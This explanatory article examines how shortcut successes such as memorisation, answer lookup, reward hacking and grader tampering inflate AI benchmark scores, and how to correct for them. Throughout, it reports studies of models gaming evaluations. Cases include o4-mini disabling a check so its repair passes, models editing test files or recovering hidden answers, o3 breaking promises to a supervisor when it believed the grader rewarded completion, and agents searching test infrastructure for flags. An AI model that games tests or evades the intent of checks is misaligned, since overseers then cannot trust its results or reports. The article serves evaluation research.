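# Right answers for wrong reasons: how shortcut successes distort measured AI capabilities and forecasts

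## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to compare products, and forecasters use them to judge how fast AI is improving. Most benchmarks score only the result of an attempt, such as a numerical answer or whether a repaired program now runs. A system can therefore pass a task without the ability its designers meant to test. It may guess, look the answer up, remember it from training or exploit a weakness in the scoring. Such a pass counts as much as any other, so anyone who reads the score as a measure of ability will overestimate the system.

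In the early 1900s a German horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to body movements its trainer made without knowing it. A century later researchers found similar behaviour in neural networks. Image classifiers that seemed to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, and language models that judged whether two sentences contradicted each other relied on the presence of words such as "not". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such strategies shortcuts and defines them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Those earlier networks took one input and returned one output, but current systems can also act on their surroundings, so they have many more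 ways to reach a right answer.

### One task from start to finish

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and takes many steps to finish a task. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control loop around the model. The grader determines whether the result passes or fails, and can be an answer key, a set of software tests, another model or a person.

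SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2024, shows how these parts fit together. Each of its 500 tasks is built from a real problem that the programmers of an open-source Python project had already fixed. One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django checks new usernames against a pattern of permitted characters, and the pattern wrongly accepted names that ended in a line break.

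The agent receives the unrepaired code and the bug report, but not the tests. In a straightforward run, the model would first issue a command to search the code for the username check. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result, and the model then opens the right file and finds the pattern. The pattern ends in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The model replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text, and makes the same change in a second place. It then perhaps runs a few checks before submitting.

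*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the grader then runs two sets of tests on the changed code. The first set contains tests that failed before the repair and must now pass, and the second contains tests that passed before and must still pass. The agent scores one on the task if every test passes and zero otherwise. An agent that passes 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80%.

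This is outcome-only scoring, in which the grader looks at the final result and ignores how the agent reached it. The score doesn't depend on the transcript, or log, which is the full record of the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. That record could matter a good deal in the Django case. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a memory test in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's identification number, reproduced the new username pattern and even the line numbers of the change. An agent that recites the published repair gets the same score of one as an agent that diagnoses the fault.

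A pass-or-fail result also hides differences in the quality of the work. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared each of 1,136 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified with other successful runs at the same task. It classed 20.2% as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% as "lucky", meaning that the agent succeeded through blind retries, missing checks or similarly disorderly work. A lucky pass need not be a shortcut. Of the 122 lucky runs, 42 reached a correct repair through sheer persistence, and 15 followed a valid but unusual approach. The 41 in which inadequate tests accepted an incomplete repair are more troubling, and they make up about 3.6% of all passes.

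### Why evaluators score outcomes

The most obvious reason benchmarks ignore transcripts, despite how much information they contain, is that reviewing them takes too much work. A set of software tests runs in minutes and gives the same result every time, whereas OpenAI's later audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks needed at least six experienced engineers for each task. Scoring only outcomes also looks objective, but only the application of the rule is objective, since someone still had to decide what the tests should check.

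Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends grading what an agent produced rather than requiring a particular sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. The same guide says that Anthropic does not take scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. The two pieces of advice are compatible, because an evaluator can let the agent choose its method and still want to know whether it did the task at all.

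Scoring the method itself is difficult. *ClawTrack* (2026), which rated the conduct of agents in 13,641 runs, reports a correlation of 0.466 between the quality of the process and success at the task. The two are related, but most of the variation in one is independent of the other. Whether that independent part is information or noise depends on the rater. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), scores from four AI judges with between 4 and 14 billion parameters added no detectable information beyond a run's outcome and cost. Scores from a judge with 32 billion parameters, which read the same transcripts, did. Transcripts are therefore valuable evidence, but a process score from a weak judge may be less useful than a plain pass or fail.

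It becomes harder to infer an agent's method from its result as tasks get longer and agents get more freedom. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly through knowledge, recall or a guess, but in few other ways. An agent working for hours may take thousands of actions, and each new tool gives it access to more material, such as web pages that discuss the task, the project's later history and sometimes the scoring code. The grader still checks only a few conditions at the end. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by examining files left over from previous attempts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that even rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut, so they want evaluators to examine transcripts routinely.

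### From score to ability

People usually care about a benchmark score because of three inferences they draw from it, each of which needs its own justification. They use the score to infer what a model can do, use that to predict what the model will do in the world, and use that prediction to forecast what later models will do.

A benchmark score measures an ability only if agents need that ability to pass and having it is enough to pass. Shortcuts let agents pass without the ability, while faulty tasks, missing tools and over-strict graders can fail agents that have it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic corrected such faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Britain's AI Security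 Institute (AISI) also warns that bugs can make evaluators underestimate an agent if they look only at pass rates. A raw score can therefore be too high or too low, and errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out unnoticed.

A benchmark score measures the model and its scaffold together. Brand and Denain report that the same version of DeepSeek R1 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their tools and 57.6% with the scaffold that the model's developer used.

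Even a score free of all these faults may not measure the ability it is named for. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or no definition. Slightly under half came with no reported justification or evidence that they measured it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) analyzed the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured different things, model rankings should agree more closely on two reasoning benchmarks than on one of each, but they did not. The same pattern could appear if models improve at everything at once, so the result does not show that the benchmarks measure nothing. But it makes it hard to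 justify treating a high "reasoning" score as evidence about reasoning in particular. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, therefore treats ability as a separate quantity that evaluators must estimate from scores.

### From ability to usefulness or danger

Even if an agent can do what a benchmark tests, its score predicts success at work outside the benchmark only if the test tasks resemble that work and cover the parts that decide success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked this for SWE-bench Verified. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. Because such judgements vary, METR also resubmitted 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers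 approved only 68% of those, and METR used that figure as its baseline.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were for style and project conventions, which the tests never covered. Others were for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, and these also cast doubt on the earlier step from score to ability. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after review, and that better prompting might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study also dates from 2025.

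Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks are meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change of scaffold or environment. They are replying to the objection that an unforeseen route to the right result still gives the customer what they paid for. Their reply seems right for most shortcuts. A memorised repair, for example, doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. The reply is weaker when the shortcut would also be available in practice, as when a programmer can search the web for a known solution.

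Judging whether a model is dangerous requires different evidence from judging whether it is useful. If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42%, which would worry a business that relies on it. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%, and one success may be enough for an attacker. Public benchmarks may also leave out the most dangerous abilities. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks, which found none that tested abilities central to a loss of human control, such as evading oversight or self-replication. Scores on those benchmarks, whether high or low, are therefore weak evidence about such dangers. Developers run specialised tests to decide when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards, but shortcuts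 can distort those tests too.

### From today's ability to a forecast

People who forecast from benchmark scores assume that past progress is a guide to future progress and that a point on the benchmark will keep representing the same amount of ability. If shortcuts account for a steady share of passes, the score overstates ability, but its growth may still be informative. The score grows faster than the ability if that share rises.

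Forecasters judge themselves by calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. The Alignment Forum's *Calibration* shows how this differs from accuracy with an example of two people. One is 60% confident in each prediction and right 60% of the time, while the other is 99% confident and right 90% of the time. Only the first is well calibrated, even though the second is right more often.

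A forecaster can be well calibrated about benchmark scores but poorly calibrated about the abilities behind them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance, for each of ten benchmarks, that a model will pass a certain mark by the end of the year. Seven of the predictions come true, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. But on three of those seven, the model passed only because it had memorised answers. If the forecaster meant that models would acquire the ten abilities behind the benchmarks, only four predictions came true, and 70% was far too confident. The forecaster's record won't show this mistake, because the forecasts were judged using scores that counted memorised answers as correct.

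A survey of AI forecasts shows how hard benchmark scores are to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed predictions that 421 people had made about AI progress in 2025. For FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had lowered the score, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. OpenAI later audited 138 of the tasks and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The forecasters may therefore have overestimated the quality of the test more than the progress of the models. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

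The same forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who placed third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, but this result is a reason not to assume that benchmark scores always outpace real-world effects.

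Epoch AI also points to a disagreement about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expected it around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Much of the difference comes from how far each trusts benchmarks as a sign of progress towards it. Two people with these views could make the same correct prediction of next year's scores, so scores alone cannot settle the disagreement.

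## When a success counts as reached for the wrong reasons

A shortcut success is a pass that a system achieves without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Whether a pass counts as one depends on what the system did and on what someone wants to infer from the score, so the same action can be a shortcut on one test and what another test is meant to measure.

Web search can be a legitimate method on one benchmark and a shortcut on another. BrowseComp tests how well agents browse the web, so searching for an answer there uses the ability being measured. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the competitor must break into a vulnerable system or examine its files to recover a secret string called a flag. Competitors and organisers later posted solutions to many of the puzzles online. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation,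 reviewed its own transcripts, it found three runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by finding the answer on the web. The searching was competent, but it is not evidence that GPT-5 can write an exploit. Even on BrowseComp, search would be a shortcut if an agent found a posted copy of the answer key and never visited the pages that the questions are about.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a test score supports a claim about an ability only if agents need that ability to succeed on the test.

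### Kinds of shortcut

The simplest shortcut is a lucky guess. A model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right. Guessing rarely works when there are many possible answers. Every model in CAISI's review tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Repeated attempts improve the odds. Shao and colleagues describe a case from the construction of another benchmark, EdgeBench, in which an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed the fixed random seed. Its luck then varied from game to game, and it benefited from the best of 311 tries.

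Flawed reasoning can also produce the right answer. If a pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes, a grader who sees only the answer will mark it correct. Shao and colleagues constructed a similar case in which an agent had to work out from data which variables caused which. The program that generated the data happened to list causes before their effects. The agent's code relied on that order, and its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639. The same approach would have produced nonsense on data in any other order.

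A model may have memorised the solution during training, as Gemini 3 Flash evidently had with the Django repair. Memorised solutions are hard to detect because the agent doesn't have to do anything unusual. Shao and colleagues sorted 53 runs on FrontierScience, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research problems, by hand and found three in which the model used no tools and answered from memory.

Answer lookup was much more common in that sample. The agent copied the solution from the scientific paper behind the question in 38 of the 53 runs, and derived the answer in only 12. Cutting off internet access prevents this kind of lookup, but an agent can still recall an answer from memory or find it in the test environment, as CAISI discovered when agents found a Cybench flag in a configuration file.

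Sometimes the agent produces new work that passes the tests without doing the task. OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a program in which an internal check failed whenever certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but the model disabled the check, and its repair passed the tests.

Tampering with the grader means interfering with whatever decides pass or fail, such as the tests or the grading program. CAISI saw several models edit test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this did not raise their scores because the scoring system restores the original files before grading.

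### Definitions of cheating

Cheating is a narrower category than shortcut success. METR defines it as behaviour that improves a model's result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw the model use its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. In another task, the model recovered hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A lucky guess or a memorised solution would not count as cheating under this definition, although either can inflate a score just as much.

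Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, use CAISI's definition, under which a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how evaluators have implemented it, and so undermines the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model gets information that reveals the solution, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. Neither definition requires that the model intended to deceive anyone.

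Many researchers use the term "reward hacking" instead. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes it as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour. The term covers both training and testing, and a habit rewarded in training may reappear when evaluators test the model.

### A test with three links

Shao and colleagues check whether the set-up exposes a shortcut, the agent takes it, and the grader credits the result. They look for all three because a suspicious action in a transcript does not prove that the score is wrong.

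The audit cleared several runs in which a shortcut was available but the agent did not use it. One task in AutoLab, a benchmark of long optimisation problems, asked for a fast program to join two database tables. The expected number of matches and a checksum were in the test environment, and a program could have returned them immediately, but the agent never read them and wrote a real join. In another benchmark, agents opened a file of held-out data but did not use it in what they submitted.

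One case is an exception to the chain. An agent asked to summarise a book chapter read it and then stopped without writing anything, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks. The agent had not taken a shortcut in any ordinary sense, but Shao and colleagues still class the score as misleading. That seems right, since the pass required no ability to summarise.

The most instructive case is a task in *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) that asks the agent for a network that sorts any 16 values with as few comparators as possible. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares two values and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The starting design has 80 comparators, and the reference design, which anyone can find in the published literature, has 60. The grader can check a submission conclusively, because a network that sorts all 65,536 sequences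 of sixteen zeros and ones sorts any 16 values.

Shao and colleagues found that the task's own metadata identified the published 60-comparator network, that the agent submitted this network with no sign of a search in the transcript, and that the grader gave it the full score of 1.0. They conclude that the score measured the agent's recovery of a public design when it should have measured its ability to search for one.

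The network itself is sound, so whether this success counts depends on what it is meant to show. Xu and colleagues say an agent can improve on the standard design by reproducing a layout from the literature or by running a careful search. The first is enough for someone who only wants to know whether an agent can supply a good sorting network. But Xu and colleagues present AutoLab as a test of sustained improvement through hours of trial and measurement, and this run contained none. Shao and colleagues are right about that claim, and they recommend replacing the task with one that has no public solution. A working network with 59 comparators would also have removed the doubt, because the agent could not have copied it from the literature. Both papers call 60 comparators optimal, but mathematicians have proved only that at least 55 are necessary, so a network with 59 has not been ruled out.

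The audit covered 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks, and the share in which it found a problem ranged from zero to 67% depending on the benchmark. The share was highest on FrontierScience, where 331 of 494 passing runs were affected. The two models tested there, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, had similar rates (65.0% and 69.7%), so the weakness probably lies more in the benchmark than in either model. The true rate may be higher, because the AI judge that read the transcripts missed 9 of the 38 copied solutions in the hand-sorted sample.

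The second-highest figure, 24 of 36 AutoLab tasks, needs more caution. Shao and colleagues present it as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", but their appendix shows that it counts tasks where a shortcut was available, including the database join. The figure is a good reason to repair AutoLab, but it does not show that agents took shortcuts on two-thirds of the tasks.

### Wrong method and wrong motive

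In all these cases the agent used the wrong method. A model can also do the right thing for a reason its developers would not want. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which looked like seeking the coin as long as the coin stayed there.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a similar pattern in language models. The study is a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn from this to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward,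 which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two tendencies look the same from outside whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

To distinguish following developers from seeking reward, the researchers gave two copies of a model different beliefs by training them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. A model that follows its developers should do what the leadership prefers in both versions, while a reward-seeking model should do what the grader rewards.

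The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. When they described only one party's preference in preliminary experiments, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers also decided against stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The models came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Early in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy with the opposite belief. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief had grown from 16 percentage points to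 78.

The same trend appeared in trivial conflicts, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models followed the grader's preference more strongly as training went on, while conflicts between other parties changed their behaviour comparatively little. The method also identified models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. That training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

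These results have limits. To check their method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party every time on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, which is plausible but is also the explanation that suits them. The growth in reward-seeking was also much clearer on some tasks than on others, and none of the o3 figures are for the version OpenAI released.

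*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) points out that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about rewards, while a reward-seeking model may do honest work because it expects that work to score well.

This difference in motive does not matter in a test of ability. A model that repairs a program only to please a grader has still shown that it can repair the program. In a test of honesty, though, motive is much of what evaluators want to learn. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who saw only that figure would have thought the model trustworthy, so by the definition used here many of those passes were shortcut successes, even though the model broke no rule.

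### Hard cases

Task designers do not foresee every good solution, and an ingenious one can look like a shortcut. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit known vulnerabilities in server software. In one task, the exploit should make the server hang, and the grader checks only whether the server still responds. OpenAI's GPT-4o ignored the vulnerability and sent the server random data until it was overwhelmed. This is a real form of attack, so the run shows that GPT-4o could disable that server, but not that it could exploit the vulnerability the task was meant to test.

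A harder case comes from Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. The test ran the agent's program against each opponent for 100 rounds and let the program keep some information between rounds. The agent wrote a program that alternated between two stock strategies, recorded which one was winning and then stuck with it. Shao and colleagues call this a shortcut because the agent had tuned the program to the format of the test, and they doubt that it would do well in a different format. But adapting to an opponent is a large part of playing a game well. Their verdict holds only if the designers wanted one program that is strong against every opponent, and designers should state that goal if they have it.

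CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes AI reviewers that can attach a separate "unintended solution" flag to their scores. Keeping the flag separate makes sense, because a solution can surprise the task's designers and still require all the ability they wanted to test.

Breaking a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shortcut success. None of the seven representative cases that Shao and colleagues describe violated an explicit rule. Conversely, an agent that edits a file outside the permitted area has broken a rule, but its score still counts unless the edit inflated it. Whether the agent knew that looking up the answer was forbidden therefore makes no difference to measurement. It does matter for judging the agent's conduct. It also matters for comparing models, because a model that reads vague instructions strictly may score lower than an equally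 able model that reads them loosely.

METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. A small experiment published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, suggests that the effect can be large and hard to predict. When asked to train a model, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Instructions that forbade copying the reference model did not help, but adding one line that threatened disqualification for any attempt to cheat cut the number to three in ten. Ten runs from a one-week project are weak evidence about rates, but they do show that o3 could make a genuine attempt at the task.

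An agent may also take a shortcut on a task it could have solved anyway. Luo and Peng (2026) studied this in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* by giving models the same questions under three conditions: with only the permitted material, with that material plus a source containing the right answer, and with that material plus the same source altered to contain a wrong answer. In the simplest version of the experiment, scores were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one. The models' success therefore depended heavily on the answer they were given, but this comparison cannot separate how much the right answer helped from how much the wrong one hurt.

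The planted answer also hid a difference in ability. With only the permitted material, the larger of two Qwen2.5 models led the smaller by 5.0 points. When the right answer was available, the larger model trailed by 0.6 points, too little to establish which was ahead. The larger model must still have passed some questions it could answer unaided, but those questions could no longer be identified from the score.

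A pass by lookup is still a shortcut success even if the model could have solved the task, because the definition concerns how the agent reached this particular result. An evaluator can infer almost nothing from the pass about whether the model has the ability, so the pass doesn't show that the model would have failed without the lookup. The only sure way to find out is to run the task again with the shortcut blocked.

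### The objection that only results matter

Kirgis and colleagues were answering the objection that any method that gets the right result gives customers what they paid for. On that view, most of these distinctions are irrelevant, and a benchmark should reward any success.

The objection fails for several kinds of shortcut because the result is bad. After o4-mini disabled the check, the program still contained the duplicates it was meant to catch. Nobody can use an empty summary. In these cases, someone who cares only about results should want a stricter grader, because the existing one counted failures as successes.

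Memorised and looked-up solutions are different because the agent does deliver what the task asked for, but such a success carries over to other work only where the same shortcut exists. Scores can be much lower without it. FrontierScience runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, while the other runs averaged 0.403. A laboratory with an unanswered question has no such paper to copy, so the lower figure is a better guide to how much an agent would help.

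The reply answers only part of the objection. An engineer who needs to sort 16 values should use the published network, and an agent that fetches it has done the job. An attacker who wants to exploit an old vulnerability can look for a published method, just as an agent can during a test. If people will use the agent on problems whose solutions are already public, and it will have the same access to those solutions as in the test, a score that includes lookups is the right one to consult. That score will mislead them about a design problem nobody has solved or a vulnerability nobody has written about.

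## How to calculate the inflation

Once evaluators have decided which passes count as shortcuts, they can calculate how much those passes raise the score. Suppose an agent passes 60 of the 100 tasks on a test. An auditor reads the transcripts and finds that the agent looked up the answer in 24 of those passes. The evaluators then block the lookups and run the whole test again, and the agent passes 50.

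The pass rate P is 60%. The shortcut share q is the fraction of passes that came from a shortcut, which is 24/60 or 40%. The solve rate S counts only honest passes, meaning those the agent reached without a shortcut:

S = P(1 − q) = 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

In the rerun the agent passed 14 more tasks than the 36 it had solved honestly the first time. If it solved those 36 again, the extra 14 must come from the 24 tasks on which it had used a lookup. The fraction of shortcut passes that the agent can replace with honest ones, r, is therefore 14/24, or about 0.58. The pass rate with the shortcut blocked is the closed-environment rate C:

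C = S + Pqr = 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.40 × 14/24 = 0.50

An evaluator who has measured P, q and C can rearrange this to find r = (C − S)/(Pq).

The inflation ratio divides the reported score by a corrected one. Against the solve rate it is 60/36, or 1.67, and against the closed-environment rate it is 60/50, or 1.2. The pass rate cancels out of both:

P/S = 1/(1 − q)

P/C = 1/(1 − q(1 − r))

Anyone reporting inflation should therefore say which corrected score they used. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents solving hacking puzzles, uses P/S and calls it the inflation multiplier.

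P overstates what the agent can do because it treats r as 1, as if the agent could have solved every task on which it took a shortcut. S understates it because it treats r as 0. In the example, S counts as failures 14 tasks that the agent went on to solve. Real tests also show that models can solve some tasks on which they would otherwise take shortcuts. In the hacking study, solve rates rose when the prompt discouraged cheating, apparently because models that would have searched for a solution attempted the puzzle instead and sometimes succeeded. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report by Jain from the coding-tool company Cursor, found that one model had looked up most of its successful repairs but lost a much smaller part of its score when Cursor blocked the lookups.

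Since r lies between 0 and 1, C must lie between S and P. An evaluator who has audited the transcripts but cannot rerun the evaluation can still report that range, which is 36% to 60% in the example.

### What the rerun assumes

The formula for C assumes that blocking the shortcut doesn't change the other results, so the 36 honest passes would succeed again and the 40 failures would fail again. But cutting off the internet can make an honest pass fail if the agent can no longer install software packages it legitimately needs. Cursor's closed environment still allowed downloads from approved package registries for this reason. A failure can also become a pass if the agent searched for an answer on its first attempt and solves the task itself when no answer is available.

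The agent may also find another shortcut. When Kouremetis and colleagues gave their strictest warning against cheating, web searches for solutions fell sharply, but seven models looked for the answer in the test infrastructure for the first time. An evaluator who blocks one shortcut therefore also has to audit the rerun.

If the agent had passed only 33 tasks in the rerun, r would be −3/24. A negative fraction is meaningless here, so the evaluator would know that the closed environment had broken something or that the result was due to chance.

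Chance can shift these figures substantially. Kouremetis and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which a model had not cheated on a task, and found that one run passed and the other failed in 18.9% of pairs. With that much variation, chance could easily move the rerun score on a 100-task test by 9 tasks in either direction. C could then be anywhere from 41% to 59%, and P/C from about 1.0 to 1.5. Evaluators can narrow the range by running each task several times.

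### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

The auditor is often another AI model, and it makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of honest passes. On average, it will flag 19.2 of the 24 shortcut passes and 1.8 of the 36 honest ones, for a total of 21 out of 60. The measured shortcut share is then 35% instead of the true 40%, and the corrected solve rate is 39%.

If d is the share of shortcuts the auditor catches, e the share of honest passes it wrongly flags, and f the share of all passes it flags, then

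f = dq + e(1 − q)

and solving for q gives

q = (f − e)/(d − e) = (0.35 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that grade answers. To find d and e, people label a sample of transcripts by hand and compare their labels with the auditor's.

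An uncorrected audit can overcount or undercount shortcuts. Lee and colleagues show that misses and false alarms cancel at one true rate, which is 20% for this auditor. It reports too few shortcuts when they make up more than 20% of passes and too many when they make up less. It would report 5% even on a test without any shortcuts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the counts from its AI monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. AISI had revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which was necessary because a count is a lower bound only if the misses outnumber the false alarms.

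The corrected figure is also uncertain. Suppose the 80% and 5% were estimated from 50 shortcut passes and 50 honest passes that people labelled. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% interval for q of about 22% to 58%, which corresponds to a solve rate of 25% to 47%. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 60 passes to audit, so more labels alone would not remove it.

In Shao and colleagues' audit of FrontierScience, the AI judge missed 9 of the 38 copied solutions in the hand-sorted sample and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine derivations. Correcting for these error rates with the formula raises the shortcut share from the reported 67% to about 84%. The estimate is rough because 12 genuine derivations are too few to measure a false-alarm rate well, and the judge also flagged a few shortcuts of other kinds.

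The correction divides by d − e, the gap between how often the auditor flags shortcuts and how often it flags honest work, so a small gap magnifies every error in the other numbers. The gap can also differ between models. Suppose a second model also has a 40% shortcut share, but its lookups are harder to detect, so the auditor catches only 60% of them and flags 27% of the model's passes. Correcting with the first model's error rates gives a shortcut share of 29%, which makes the second model appear to take fewer shortcuts than the first when their shares are the same.

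The same arithmetic applies to a judge that marks answers right or wrong, and Fiedler (2026) found an extreme case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a gap of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's. The judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the deficit to 33.0 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap for each model before trusting any correction, and making weaker claims when it is small.

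### Correct solutions that the grader rejects

Some of the agent's failures may be correct solutions that the grader wrongly rejected. For example, OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found tests that required details the task never mentioned. Suppose the grader wrongly rejected honest, correct solutions to 6 of the 40 failed tasks in the invented test, and rejects them again in the rerun. The agent can then solve 56 tasks, the 50 it passed with the shortcut blocked plus these six.

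If w is the share of all tasks on which the grader rejects a correct solution, the net error in the reported score is

P − (C + w) = Pq(1 − r) − w = 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04

The reported 60% is therefore only 4 points too high. If the number of wrongly rejected solutions were 10, the errors would cancel. If it were 14, the score would be 4 points too low, even though 40% of the passes would still be shortcuts.

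An evaluator who corrects only one of the two errors can make the estimate worse. Blocking the shortcut but leaving the faulty tests in place gives 50%, which is further from 56% than the original score was. The solve rate of 36% is further still. An evaluator who audits only the passes can find reasons to lower the score but not to raise it.

### Experiments that plant the answer

Researchers can also deliberately put a shortcut into the test and measure how much it raises the score. Luo and Peng did this when they gave models a source with either the right answer or a wrong one. They use the term "success provenance" for the question of whether a success depended on information the agent picked up during the test.

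Each model made 540 attempts under each condition, using 135 questions and four retrieval methods. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.0% with only the permitted material and 70.9% when the right answer was also available. Qwen2.5-32B went from 72.0% to 83.3%. These pairs are C and P for a test with the same shortcut on every question, and they give inflation ratios of 1.34 and 1.16. The stronger model had less to gain because it could already answer more of the questions.

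When the planted source gave a wrong answer, scores fell to 45.0% and 64.3%. That source had the same form as the one with the correct answer, so having an extra source to read cannot explain the higher scores with the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that success across the whole set of questions depended on whether the supplied answer was correct, which cannot be learned from reading transcripts.

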